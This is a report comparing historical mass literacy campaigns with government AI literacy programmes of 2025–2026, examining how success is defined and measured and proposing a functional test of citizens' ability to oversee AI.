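# What mass literacy campaigns predict about programmes to help the public understand AI

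## Mass literacy campaigns and the AI programmes compared with them

A mass literacy campaign is an organised effort to teach very large numbers of adults to read and write within a fixed and usually short period. Governments ran dozens of them in the twentieth century, in countries as different as the Soviet Union, Cuba, Tanzania and India, and several announced at the end that few adults were still illiterate. In recent years governments have started broadly similar efforts, offering free, short courses intended to teach millions of ordinary adults about artificial intelligence (AI). This report calls such courses and campaigns public AI understanding programmes.

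Most of the hopes behind these programmes are economic, but some concern democratic oversight. Democratic oversight here means the ways citizens check and correct those who build and govern advanced AI, either directly or through representatives, courts, journalists and public bodies.

The AI programmes are too new to have much of a record, but literacy campaigns go back a century. A forecaster can therefore start from a base rate (how often similar past efforts succeeded) and adjust for the differences, which are considerable. New readers can practise on everyday text such as street signs, while knowledge about AI goes out of date within months. Most people who take an AI course can already read and have a device to take it on. But the organisers face much the same problem. They have to reach millions of busy adults cheaply, through partners or teachers with little training, and they have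 promised to teach a large number of people.

### Kinds of literacy effort

H. S. Bhola, an Indian scholar who studied eight campaigns for UNESCO, the UN education agency, called a campaign politically "hot" and a programme politically "cool". Hanemann (2015) explains in *The Evolution and Impact of Literacy Campaigns and Programmes 2000–2014* that a campaign has a deadline, a sense of crusade and often a political movement behind it, while a programme is one of many items on a government's list. Bhola admitted that real cases mix the two. *Adult Literacy in the Third World* (Lind and Johnston, 1986), a review for the Swedish aid agency, sorts them more finely by scale and purpose.

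A one-off mass campaign tries to reach every illiterate adult in a country within a year or two. Lind and Johnston found only four clear examples, in Cuba, Nicaragua, southern Vietnam and Somalia. In each, a movement with wide popular support had recently taken power, one language served most of the population, and no more than 1.5 million people needed teaching. Classes generally had five students or fewer. The volunteer teachers trained for about five days, and the organisers kept up publicity and social pressure until the last week. Larger or poorer countries spread the same method over a series of campaigns, each with its own target group, and struggled to maintain enthusiasm after the first two or three.

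The selective, work-linked programme teaches reading and job skills together to a group of workers in one industry or farming area. Its justification comes from human capital theory, which treats education as an investment that raises output. Organisers of a small scheme cannot count on a national sense of urgency, so they have to convince each learner that the classes are worth the time. In one Iranian project, prospective students asked to be paid to attend.

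Botswana, Kenya and Brazil all had long-running general programmes, which offer classes to anyone who wants them, usually through a department of the education ministry. The state provides access and some advertising but leaves recruitment to local officials. According to Lind and Johnston, this commonly leads to high enrolment followed by heavy drop-out. People who choose to join a course also tend to differ from those who do not, so their progress is a poor guide to what the course would do for everyone else.

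Churches, trade unions, cooperatives and single ministries run small literacy projects. Their teachers can fit the lessons to local life and notice who is falling behind. These projects do not change a national literacy rate, but governments have used them as pilots.

### Seven efforts and their official results

The results below are official, meaning they come from the governments that ran the campaigns or from agencies that worked with them. Hanemann notes that most countries still estimate literacy from censuses, household surveys or years of schooling, and sort everyone into literate or illiterate. Such estimates capture nominal literacy, which counts a person as literate because of a certificate, a census answer or attendance at a course. A person with a certificate may still lack functional literacy, the ability to use reading, writing and arithmetic for real tasks in their own life.

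**The Soviet Union, 1919–1939.** A decree of December 1919 required all illiterate people aged 8 to 50 to learn to read. The new government wanted citizens who could follow its politics and work in its industries. Lind and Johnston report that state employees who could not read had to learn or lose their jobs. By official figures, illiteracy fell from 70% to 13% over the twenty years. Primary schooling expanded greatly in the same period, so the campaign accounts for only part of the fall.

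In 1961, Fidel Castro's government set out to end illiteracy in Cuba within the year and to draw the rural poor into the revolution. It closed secondary school classes and sent the students out to teach, many of them living with rural families and sharing their work. Learners finished by writing a letter to Castro, and the letters show that their ability varied widely. According to official figures, illiteracy fell from 24% to 4%. The government then gave every learner a second reading book and continued with follow-up classes. About twenty years later, it declared that adults had won the "battle" for a sixth-grade education.

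UNESCO and the United Nations Development Programme ran the **Experimental World Literacy Programme** from about 1967 to 1973, with work-linked projects in eleven countries, including Algeria, Ecuador, India, Iran and Mali. They wanted to measure the economic returns of literacy and prepare for a world campaign. The programme defined "functional" literacy narrowly, as reading tied to a particular job. By the agencies' own figures, the projects reached about a million people and made about 120,000 functionally literate, about 97,000 of them in Tanzania. In their joint assessment in 1976, the agencies blamed planners for treating literacy as a technical exercise and concluded that a world campaign was no closer.

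**Tanzania, 1971–1983.** The Tanzanian government expanded its part of the UNESCO experiment into a series of national campaigns that combined political mobilisation with practical lessons about crops and work. The campaigns benefited from Swahili, an African language that most of the population spoke. The government paid volunteer teachers a small allowance, tested learners every two to four years, and distributed simple reading material widely. According to official figures, illiteracy fell from 67% before the campaigns to 20% after them. Primary schooling became nearly universal over the same years.

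**Nicaragua, 1980.** The Sandinista movement overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in July 1979. The following March, it sent out literacy volunteers for five months. Besides teaching people to read and write, the campaign aimed to bring the poor into the new political order and to re-educate the young volunteers through contact with them. Most speakers of minority languages had to wait for a second round. According to official figures, illiteracy fell from 50% to 13%.

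**India's Total Literacy Campaigns, from 1988.** India's government set up a National Literacy Mission to make 80 million people aged 15 to 35 functionally literate by 1995. It worked mainly through district campaigns, which local officials and volunteers ran as part of the national programme. Each learner received about 200 hours of lessons. The model came from the southern state of Kerala, where a volunteer body called the People's Science Movement started it (Boughton 2023, *Mass Literacy Campaigns*). Officials declared Kerala's Ernakulam district fully literate in 1990 and the whole state in 1991. Kerala had the highest literacy rate of any Indian state before the campaign began, so it was a favourable place to test the model.

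**"Yo, sí puedo", from 2001.** A Cuban teaching institute designed this method ("Yes, I can") for export. The course has 65 video or television lessons over about three months, with a local facilitator in the room. It pairs each letter with a number, on the reasoning that adults who cannot read often know numbers. The institute reports that more than 7 million people in thirty countries learned to read and write this way between 2003 and 2013. An adviser to Cuba's education minister gave a lower total of 5.8 million.

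Governments' claims about literacy campaigns are hard to check. Nicaragua ran a second national campaign from 2007 to 2009 and then declared an illiteracy rate under 5%. The international table that Hanemann reproduces gives a literacy rate of 78% for the latest year on record between 2005 and 2011. That figure may come from a survey done before the campaign, so it does not necessarily contradict the government's claim, but it does not confirm it either.

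### Why funders turned away, and who wants campaigns back

Western governments began to lose interest in mass campaigns before the 1970s. Boughton, an Australian researcher in adult education, traces the change to the Cold War. After 1961, mobilising the masses to read was associated with communism, and US President Lyndon Johnson's administration pressed UNESCO to favour literacy for work. A conference of education ministers in Tehran adopted that approach in 1965, and the Experimental World Literacy Programme followed.

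After the experiment's disappointing results, interest in campaigns revived. UNESCO had Bhola study eight of them, and participants at a 1982 seminar in Udaipur, India, called for more. Boughton's account omits this episode. Lind and Johnston describe it at some length, and they also suspected that some governments liked campaigns because they could visibly show concern about poverty without having to do anything else about it.

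The decline of mass literacy campaigns became widespread in the 1990s. Donors interpreted Education for All, an international pledge made in 1990, to mean primary schools for children. The collapse of the Soviet Union weakened the political tradition that had produced most campaigns. Helen Abadzi of the World Bank argued in 1994 that adult literacy efforts had such low success rates that the bank should not fund them on a large scale.

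Critics also had educational doubts, complaining that organisers launched campaigns half-prepared, ended them too soon and provided nothing afterwards. Alan Rogers, a British scholar of adult education, attributed the rise in national literacy rates almost entirely to primary schools, and by 2008 Agneta Lind had come to a similar view. This objection is strong for the Soviet Union and Tanzania, where the campaigns ran for more than a decade while a generation of schoolchildren grew up. It has little force for Cuba or Nicaragua, since no school system can cut illiteracy by twenty or thirty percentage points within a year. The doubt in those two cases is whether officials applied a meaningful standard when they counted the new readers.

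Boughton wants mass campaigns to return, and his strongest evidence concerns the failure of the alternative. He points out that Abadzi's figures came from the Experimental World Literacy Programme, which excluded national campaigns by design, so they cannot show that campaigns fail. In 1976, UNESCO's own evaluators regretted that the planners had not studied Cuba first. Boughton's evidence that campaigns work is weaker. He helped to evaluate "Yo, sí puedo" in Timor-Leste, where basic classes reached over 200,000 people in a country that had about half a million adults at the start of the century. A new government then dissolved the campaign's local committees and dropped the follow-up phase, which was meant to prevent relapse, in which learners lose a skill months or years after finishing the course with it.

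Boughton reports that in Aboriginal communities in Australia, the method kept and graduated students at four to five times the rate of formal vocational courses. But the campaign has run in only twelve communities, with about sixteen students per intake, and the formal courses lead to a recognised qualification and may well be more demanding.

Much of this depends on whether a campaign that worked in one political setting can work in another. Boughton himself holds that campaigns draw their power from movements for equality and independence. Lind and Johnston said much the same, and were cautious about transferring campaigns because nearly all the successes they could find were under governments remaking their societies. States that called their programmes "campaigns" without such upheaval had done worse. Governments have been using the word again since 2000, including in Latin America, South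 Africa and Indonesia. Hanemann found that most of the large recent campaigns set their targets too high and underestimated the work.

Harvey Graff and Robert Arnove, two American historians of education, make a more guarded case for reviving mass campaigns. Their *National Literacy Campaigns and Movements* surveys four centuries of attempts, beginning with the Protestant Reformation. They value a national campaign's power to mobilise people and money, and worry that donors' preference for decentralised and private schooling weakens the state's ability to run one. But they see a campaign as only the start of an effort that takes decades. They argue that it needs local initiative as well as national will, will always miss or antagonise a minority, and must eventually give way to good schools for the young.

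They also warn against what Graff calls the literacy myth, the belief that learning to read leads by itself to economic growth, social mobility and democratic practice. It is easy to form a similar belief about AI courses.

### The AI programmes in late 2026

Britain has one of the largest targets, which is to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030 through AI Skills Boost, a programme the prime minister announced in June 2025. Eleven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Barclays, provide the courses with the government, and some courses take less than 20 minutes. The aims in the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) are to help employees adapt, direct support to the groups that most need it, and spread the use of AI to raise productivity. These all concern work, and none involves holding companies or ministers to account.

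By January 2026 the partners had recorded about a million course completions. These are courses and not people, and they include advanced training in data science and courses that the companies gave their own staff. Without the number who started, nobody can work out a completion rate, the share of those enrolled who stay to the end whether or not they learned anything. Nor does the total yield a pass rate, the share who pass a final test. (Literacy reports use that second term loosely, sometimes for a share of those enrolled and sometimes for a share of those who finished or sat the test.)

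Canada's programme comes closer to civic education. The federal government launched its National AI Literacy Initiative in September 2026 with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a research institute in Edmonton that had taught the public about AI for about a decade. The plan in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) has three parts:

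- a three-hour course for up to one million students in colleges and universities, which institutions can offer from 21 September 2026;
- a course in six chapters for more than 50,000 school teachers, with classroom materials;
- a course for the general public, Essentials for Canadians, which community organisations are to offer first and which everyone will later be able to take directly.

Learners are meant to understand AI, then use it and, if they choose, build with it. The ministry wants them to assess what an AI system produces, recognise bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and decide where AI belongs in their own lives. These skills would mostly help them judge AI as consumers. The Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026) objected in October that the initiative puts adoption before safety.

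The public course is the part that most resembles a mass campaign. *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month* (Cole, 2026) reported that Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, had promised the course for December 2026 and described it as a 90-minute course for every Canadian. Solomon gave no exact date, and no report of its opening had appeared by 5 December.

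Programmes in other countries differ in length and target. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor opened Finland's Elements of AI in 2018, aiming to teach 1% of Finns what AI can and cannot do, and later offered it across the European Union. It is the oldest of the well-known courses and by far the most demanding, taking tens of hours. In January 2024, Malaysia's government and the chipmaker Intel launched AI untuk Rakyat ("AI for the people"), an online course of about four hours meant to raise awareness among a million people. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission followed in November 2025 with YUVA AI for All, a course of four and a half hours meant to give 10 million people a basic grounding in AI.

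None of these AI programmes is a mass campaign like Cuba's. They set targets as a campaign does, but no movement supports them, no volunteers move in with families to teach them, and nobody loses a job for staying away. Britain's scheme is closest in purpose to the work-linked literacy programmes, though far larger, and Canada's public course is closest to the long-running general programme, open to anyone who wants to attend. The AI courses are also very short. A learner in an Indian district campaign had about 200 hours of lessons, and even "Yo, sí puedo", which its designers meant to be quick, takes three months. People who can already read need less time to learn a new subject, so the hours are not strictly comparable, but 90 minutes leaves little time for practice.

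Several of the courses try to serve both work and citizenship. A 1972 experiment with rural women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh gives some reason for caution about combining aims. Its organisers taught one group to read, using texts about child health, gave another group practical demonstrations of child care, and gave a third group both. Lind and Johnston report that the women who had only the demonstrations learned most about child care, and that only the reading group became literate enough to keep the skill. The women who had both did less well on each. The result suggests that people will not automatically gain civic understanding by learning workplace skills, but one trial on other subjects half a century ago cannot settle how to design an AI course.

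Assessors can define a literacy campaign's success by its efficiency rate, the number of lasting learners as a share of everyone who enrolled. A lasting learner is someone who still meets the functional standard when tested well after the course. Public AI understanding programmes have no agreed standard of this kind. Cam Linke, the head of Amii, describes the Canadian public course as leaning to the civic side and hopes that such teaching will help people through difficult discussions about AI. When asked in an interview published on the news site BetaKit what would make an average Canadian "AI literate", Linke replied, "I'm not sure I have a specific metric", and offered the word "agency" (Cole, 2026, *Q&A*).

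Agency could mean using a chatbot with confidence, or refusing to use one. It could also mean noticing that a public body has delegated a decision to a machine, and knowing whom to challenge. Would courses like these help citizens oversee advanced AI, and what would people need to be able to do after a course for it to count as having helped?

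## Setting the standard: what a person must be able to do

Evaluators in Kenya tested 291 graduates of a national literacy programme. Of these, 29% could read and understand a short text about daily life, 51% could manage simple sentences but nothing longer, and the remaining 20% fell below that. An official could accurately report that 80% of the graduates were literate, or only 29%, depending on whether the standard was understanding a simple sentence or a short text.

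*Adult Literacy* (Abadzi, 2003), a review for the World Bank's evaluation department, collected these results along with others from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and several of them show similar gaps. Whether a programme "worked" depends heavily on what its assessors ask people to do. Assessors therefore need to choose the standard before they see the results, so that organisers can't pick the one that suits them.

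### UNESCO's changing definition

UNESCO adopted its best-known definition of literacy in 1958. According to the education specialist Rosa María Torres, it described a person who can read and write, with understanding, a short and simple statement about their everyday life. This is an undemanding standard, but it does require understanding. Governments seldom checked for that, so the statistics recorded nominal literacy rather than the skill UNESCO had defined. Abadzi notes that even UNESCO worked out literacy rates from the number of children who reached the fourth grade.

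Later definitions moved towards functional literacy. A UNESCO expert meeting on literacy assessment produced a working definition. In the wording Adama Ouane reproduces, literacy includes interpreting, creating, communicating and computing with written materials, and involves "a continuum of learning". *A historical review of global efforts on adult literacy education* (Fute, Wan and Oubibi, 2023) reports that by 2017 UNESCO's Institute for Lifelong Learning had added attitudes and values, digital text, and the ability to keep up as demands change.

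On the continuum view, literacy is a matter of degree, with no line between literate and illiterate people. A person can be literate enough for one task but not for another. Hanemann calls this the more nuanced idea, but adds that worldwide agreement on how to define literacy is still hard to reach.

The continuum makes it easier to judge a campaign fairly. A woman who could not recognise a letter in January and can read a simple sentence in December has learned something valuable, yet she would fail if the pass mark were set at the short text. But almost any programme can claim to have moved people along a continuum. The Kenyan evaluators dealt with both problems by reporting how many people reached each level. An assessor can do the same and still say in advance which level counts as success.

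### What graduates could do with what they read

Evaluators in Tanzania tested 269 learners in 1990 and found that 60% could read a story longer than a paragraph. Three quarters of those who had completed the course could add, subtract, multiply and divide three-figure numbers. Only half could read, understand and solve a written problem from real life that used the same kind of arithmetic, so some who could do the plain sums could not yet apply them.

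In Ghana, graduates of a World Bank project read aloud fluently from the Bible and their textbooks but understood little. The evaluators chose these graduates informally, so they may not be typical. Abadzi considers a 1999 study in Uganda the best designed of those she reviewed. The study tested about 800 graduates. Nearly all could read and answer very simple questions, such as what their own name was or who the president was, but few could answer harder questions about a text. The average score was just over 60% for comprehension and just under 40% for writing.

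The Ugandan result is also among the more favourable for defenders of adult literacy work. After 12 to 18 months, graduates read about as well as fourth-grade pupils in the country's better primary schools. But 73% of them had been to school before, for four and a half years on average, so an assessor cannot tell from their scores how much the course taught them without also knowing how well they read when they started.

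A study of an Indonesian programme in 1997 compared what graduates could read before and after. The share who could read a farming pamphlet rose from 6% to 40%, and the share who could read the instructions on medicine rose from 44% to 75%. The share who could read a newspaper rose only from 12% to 17%. The programme did quite well if its purpose was to help people farm and look after their families, but it did little to help them follow public affairs. These figures appear to be the graduates' own reports, so the true gains may have been smaller.

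People's own reports of their literacy can be misleading. In Burkina Faso, Abadzi found a correlation near zero between what people said about their reading and how well they read, which means their answers were almost no help in predicting their skill. In Bangladesh, two years after a course, 97% of graduates said that they still read, and 87% said that they wrote from time to time. When researchers tested a sample of graduates two and a half years after the course, 34.5% passed in reading and 32.4% in writing. Some of those who failed may well have read shop signs or a few familiar words, and so answered truthfully.

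REFLECT, a method that the charity ActionAid spread to dozens of countries, was designed to have learners rate their own reading ability on a scale instead of taking a final test. Early reports gave literacy rates of 86% in El Salvador and 99% in Uganda. Later evaluators visited three sites in India and judged that about a quarter of the women were becoming literate. The figures come from different places, so they are not a direct check on one another, but the difference is large.

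### The standard in countries where everyone went to school

Compulsory schooling does not close the gap between nominal and functional skill. The best evidence comes from the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), a survey run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the latest round, in 2022 and 2023, interviewers in 31 countries and economies tested adults aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and solving problems in changing situations. The survey applies the continuum idea by sorting people into levels instead of dividing them into literate and illiterate.

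The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* counts an adult as low-skilled if they score at Level 1 or below in either literacy or numeracy. People at these levels typically struggle to find one plainly stated fact in a short text, fill out a basic form or calculate with whole numbers. On average, 31% of adults are low-skilled. The figure is 13% in Japan, 24% in both England and Canada, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. Some people did not take the test, often because of language, so the OECD estimated their scores from their backgrounds. They account for about three percentage points of the average.

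Here too, the share of adults counted as lacking basic skills depends on the rule used. Meierkord (2025), in *Unequal Skills Unequal Lives*, considers only literacy and puts the share at one in four. The OECD's *Do adults have the skills they need to thrive* counts only adults who lack basic proficiency in every subject tested, and puts it at 18%.

Levels 2 and 3 matter more than lower levels for judging public claims, because adults at these levels can draw inferences from documents of several pages, interpret graphs and evaluate claims that involve numbers. About a quarter of adults in England and Canada will not be able to follow a course that assumes these abilities, even before it introduces AI.

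Adults in rich countries are also poor judges of their own skill. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, compared how Canadians rated their own performance on the PIAAC test with their actual scores, and found that the two were only loosely related. Among people with equal scores, men and university graduates were more likely to overrate themselves. Measuring an AI course's success by participants' confidence would therefore tend to make it look best among people who were already sure of themselves.

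### Whether people know how much they know about AI

Research on AI literacy has relied heavily on self-rating. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reports that researchers had published 16 AI literacy scales by mid-2024, and that 13 of them asked people to judge themselves. The other three set questions or tasks with right and wrong answers. More tests have appeared since, including a 12-question version of AICOS. Among the 2,131 German-speaking adults who took it, the typical score was 8 out of 12.

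Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 Taiwanese teachers both a self-rating questionnaire and a test. In the questionnaire, teachers rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." In one test question, they chose which of four classroom tasks related to a video game suited a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new costumes for the characters, since the other tasks needed accuracy and order. The twelve correlations between four self-rated abilities and three tested ones ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at the highest correlation, self-ratings accounted for about 6% of the differences in test scores.

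Verí pooled three other studies, all of adults, and got a correlation of 0.055 between self-ratings and scores, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 0.16. Verí does not offer this figure as an estimate for people in general, because all three studies come from one research programme and use the same family of self-rating scales, and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), a study of students, found that those who rated themselves higher tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.39, but a result like that could easily have arisen by chance.

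Poor tests may be part of the explanation, but they cannot be all of it. People who use chatbots sensibly may get a multiple-choice question about "temperature" wrong because they have never met the term, and Zhang and colleagues criticise some existing tests as too technical for teachers. But scores on AICOS and another knowledge test had a correlation of 0.58, so the two tests agree with each other far better than either is likely to agree with what people believe about themselves.

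Self-ratings can miss real learning, and they can also suggest learning that did not happen. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a workshop that improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. Their self-ratings barely changed, and did not predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they did the task. Among the Taiwanese teachers, 43 rated themselves well above their test results and 59 well below. Zhang and colleagues also analysed separately the 186 teachers with some AI literacy training, and found a group of 75 who were mildly overconfident. No such group appeared among teachers without training. The training may have raised confidence faster than knowledge, though confident teachers may also have been more likely to seek it out.

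Asking people what they usually do may measure their ability better than asking them how good they are. Verí describes a questionnaire about habits, such as whether a person verifies what a chatbot tells them. People who scored higher on it judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a chatbot.

### A gain in self-rated literacy: the LLMimic experiment

An experiment published in April 2026 shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, an online tutorial in which people play the part of a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Players predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, and then choose the better of two acceptable answers, as a model does at successive stages of its training. They also see how a model picks up stereotypes and learns to persuade.

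The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to LLMimic or to a video about the history of AI. Everyone then rated their own AI literacy on ten items, for a total between 10 and 70. The LLMimic group averaged 55.2 and the video group 51.4, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The scores reflect what people thought of their AI literacy a few minutes after a tutorial on the subject, though Fan and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in AI literacy. Given the correlations above, the ratings don't show how much people would have gained on a test.

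The experiment also measured behaviour, which many studies of this kind do not. Each participant talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or choose a particular hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower in the LLMimic group, with a plausible range of 1% to 66%. This is better evidence of a useful skill than the self-ratings are. But the skill is hard to identify, because the chatbot succeeded less often in all three situations, including the appeal for a genuine charity. Some participants may have learned to tell good requests from bad ones, and others may just have become more reluctant to agree.

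### Three standards for understanding AI

"AI literacy" covers at least three abilities that an assessor should keep apart.

**Using AI tools** means getting useful work out of them by writing a clear request, choosing a suitable tool or changing its settings. **Judging AI output** means deciding whether to believe or act on a particular result, for instance by checking a source or noticing that a summary has left something out. **Judging claims and policies about advanced AI** means weighing what companies, officials and campaigners say about powerful systems, and what governments propose to do about them. Democratic oversight depends mainly on the third ability.

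These abilities overlap, but a person can have one without the others. An accountant may use a chatbot all day and catch most of its errors, yet have no idea who is responsible for testing it before release. A retired judge who has never used one may see at once that a company should not choose its own inspector. Verí makes a similar point about workplace skills, noting that someone may know a great deal about AI and still rely on it badly, or know little about how it works and still check its answers carefully.

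Researchers have good tests for only some of these abilities. Verí sorts existing measures into four areas: knowledge and use, checking what AI claims, relying on it to the right degree, and controlling AI agents that act on a user's behalf. None of these areas covers judging public policy. The closest test in the review is a 26-question test for adults, with some questions on AI in society and on how to tell whether an AI system's claims are sound. In a sample of 800 Israelis, people who knew more about these two subjects trusted generative AI less.

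### How the British and Canadian aims measure up

Skills England, a government body, set the British standard in January 2026 with its *AI foundation skills for work benchmark*, which lists six skills. Four concern use: writing clear instructions, getting help with routine tasks, automating simple work and adjusting a tool's settings. The other two, understanding risks and analysing information with AI, include checking outputs for accuracy and spotting errors. The benchmark covers use well and judging output adequately, but it does not cover judging policy.

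It is also a nominal standard. People get a virtual badge for completing a course that covers all six skills, and the benchmark doesn't require a test. Phil Smith, the chair of Skills England, wrote on a UK government blog that the badge confirms that its holders have learned all six. A certificate of attendance can't confirm that, for the same reason it couldn't in Ghana or Bangladesh.

Canada's aims are broader than Britain's. Its literacy initiative is meant to teach people to recognise bias and misinformation, so it rates higher on judging output. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) also says that Canadians of every background should have "a meaningful voice in the public debates" about AI. No other commitment in either country comes near the standard for oversight. However, the strategy does not say what a person would need to know or do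 to have such a voice, and its training targets measure how many people the courses reach, not what they learn. It sets a firmer target for adoption, which is to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

Even the Canadian case for the training rests on self-report. The strategy cites an international survey in which 24% of Canadians said they had received any AI training and fewer than four in ten claimed moderate or high knowledge of AI. These answers show that many Canadians feel unprepared, but they cannot serve as a baseline for measuring what a course taught.

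Both governments have reasons for putting use first. The UK government wants the fastest adoption of AI in the G7 and estimates that adoption could add up to £140 billion a year to output. It also expects AI to free workers from routine tasks. The badge gives job applicants something to show an employer. The Canadian government argues that people must learn to use AI to benefit from it, and that they won't use it unless they trust it. It sees low literacy and low trust as the main obstacles.

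There is an educational argument for the same order. People who use a chatbot often will see it make mistakes, which may teach them more about its limits than a lecture would, and practice helps them remember. A worker whose employer is about to introduce AI probably needs practical help most urgently.

But familiarity can also reduce caution. Ko, Nanayakkara and Huff (2025), in *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution*, taught 12 people aged 75 and over about AI with a specially designed chatbot. The learners' ratings of their own AI literacy rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance. One learner worried that teaching people to feel comfortable with AI would make them less careful, because they would think they knew what they were doing. A single remark proves nothing about learners in general, but the conflict it raises between adoption and oversight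 is real. A government that wants more adoption will count greater trust as progress. For oversight, greater trust is good only where a system or a company has earned it, and the Israeli results suggest that better-informed people may trust AI less.

### Five questions for a citizen

No established test covers the standard for oversight, so an assessor would have to write one. The questions below are invented examples. Each has a nominal answer, which repeats something a student might have heard in a course, and a functional answer, which applies it to the case.

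| Question | A nominal answer | A functional answer |
|---|---|---|
| A company says that its new model got 95% on a medical exam and is ready to advise patients. What else would you want to know? | "AI can make mistakes, so we should be careful." | Asks how doctors scored on the same exam, who ran it, whether the model had seen the questions in training, and how real patients differ from exam questions. |
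| A council uses AI to find benefit fraud. Of 100,000 claimants, 500 are cheating. The system flags 99% of the cheats and, by mistake, 1% of everyone else. It flags your neighbour. Is she probably cheating, and what can she do? | "It's 99% accurate, so she probably is." | Works out that only about a third of the people flagged are cheating. Suggests that she ask the council for its reasons and a review by an official, then appeal or contact her councillor. |
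| A minister says that a powerful model "passed independent safety tests". The developer chose and paid the testers. What would you ask? | "Was it tested properly?" | Asks what the testers looked for, how much access they had, whether they could publish a bad result, and who could have stopped the release. |
| One expert expects AI to outdo people at most jobs within two years. Another says twenty. Should the government wait until they agree? | "Nobody can predict the future." | Separates what AI can do now from forecasts, asks about each expert's record and financial interests, and compares the cost of acting too early with the cost of acting too late. |
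| A bill would make AI developers report serious accidents to a regulator within three days. What are the best arguments for and against it? | "I'm for it, because AI has to be safe." | Gives a sound argument on each side, asks whether the regulator would have the staff and powers to act on a report, and names a fact that would change their mind. |

The question about fraud takes some arithmetic. The system catches 495 of the 500 cheats, but it also flags 1% of the 99,500 honest claimants, which is 995 people. So it flags 1,490 people in all, and 495 of them, or 33%, are cheating. A person can know that "AI can be biased" and still get this wrong, much as Tanzanian learners could do sums but not the written problem. Adults with low numeracy would find this question the hardest. The test should also be offered aloud, because a person who reads poorly may still be good at judging whether a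 minister's excuse holds up.

Markers would have to ignore which side a person takes. Someone who opposes the accident bill for good reasons should pass, and someone who supports it with only a slogan should not. If the marking favours caution or enthusiasm about AI, the test will measure whether people agree with those who wrote it.

The assessor also has to decide whether to let people use AI during the test. In ordinary life, it would often be sensible to ask a chatbot to work out the fraud problem. But *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that AI working alone does well on many of the tasks used to measure people's skill with it, so a good score on such a task is weak evidence of the person's own ability. Citizens who depended on AI for their answers would also be relying on products of the companies they were meant to oversee. It makes sense to set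 these five questions without AI and to test separately whether people can check its output.

The format of the test also matters. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), a multiple-choice test built around realistic situations sometimes predicted trainees' performance on practical AI tasks better than a general knowledge test did. The knowledge test was better at predicting how well they explained their choices in their own words. People overseeing AI need to explain their choices as well as make them, so an assessor should have them answer at least some questions in full sentences and have two markers score those answers independently.

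A reasonable pass mark would be functional answers to four of the five questions some months after the course. These answers would be compared with the ones the same people gave before it. The questions and the pass mark would need a trial first, including on people who oversee AI for a living, such as parliamentary researchers and specialist journalists. If many of them failed, the test would be too hard for everyone else.

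Some would say the test already asks too much. Most voters could not pass a similar test on banking or nuclear power, and democracies manage by leaving the details to regulators, journalists and elected representatives. This is a fair objection to requiring every adult to pass, but a weaker one to using the test to evaluate a course. A government that says its course prepares people for public debate should be able to show that more of them can take part in one afterwards. And people who leave the details to others still need some way to tell whether those others are doing their job, which is mostly what the five questions cover.

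## Counting who enrols, finishes and passes

In the 1960s and 1970s, many governments ran brief literacy courses and offered learners nothing afterwards. Abadzi describes what happened to the learners as a series of halves. A minority of eligible adults enrolled. About half of them dropped out, about half of those who stayed passed a test, and about half of those who passed later relapsed. So out of 1,000 people who enrolled, 500 finished, 250 passed and 125 became lasting learners:

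0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%

The efficiency rate is the completion rate, times the share of finishers who pass, times the share of passers who still meet the standard later. An assessor can calculate it for a course about AI in the same way as for a literacy campaign. A course with an excellent completion rate can still achieve little. If 90% of people finish, 20% of finishers pass and half of those who pass no longer meet the standard later, the efficiency rate is 9%.

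The efficiency rate leaves out everyone who never enrolled, so an assessor has to report coverage separately. A World Bank project in Bangladesh reached 2.9 million people between 1996 and 2002, exceeding its target of about 2.5 million. But they made up only about 7% of the country's illiterate adults, so the project could not have taught most illiterate adults to read, even if everyone it reached had become a lasting reader.

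### Where the 12.5% comes from

The 12.5% figure is a rule of thumb, not a measured average. Abadzi cites the 1976 assessment of the Experimental World Literacy Programme by UNESCO and the UN Development Programme for it. She warns in a footnote that the programmes were not a random sample, and that the agencies may have presented their results to counter the appeal of socialist campaigns.

The rule agrees well with the experiment's own totals, in which about 120,000 of the roughly one million people reached, or 12%, became functionally literate. But this is weak confirmation, because the rule and the totals come from the same assessment. Most of the successes were in one country, Tanzania, and the experiment did not include national campaigns, so the rule is a poor guide to what happened in Cuba or Nicaragua.

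Abadzi also collected results from 32 programmes, most of them from after 1975. The median completion rate was 78% and the median pass rate 56%. Tested pass rates ranged from 5%, in Kenya, to 88% or 89% (she gives both figures). Many programmes did not report every figure. In the study that supplied most of her data, 20 programmes reported a completion rate and 14 a pass rate. She concludes that fewer people now drop out than in the 1970s, but that pass rates have hardly changed.

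### A pass rate of what?

Suppose 100 people enrol in a course, 78 finish, 60 of those take the test and 44 pass. The organisers can truthfully report a pass rate of 44% of those enrolled, 56% of those who finished or 73% of those tested. Readers who see only the percentage can't tell which group it is based on.

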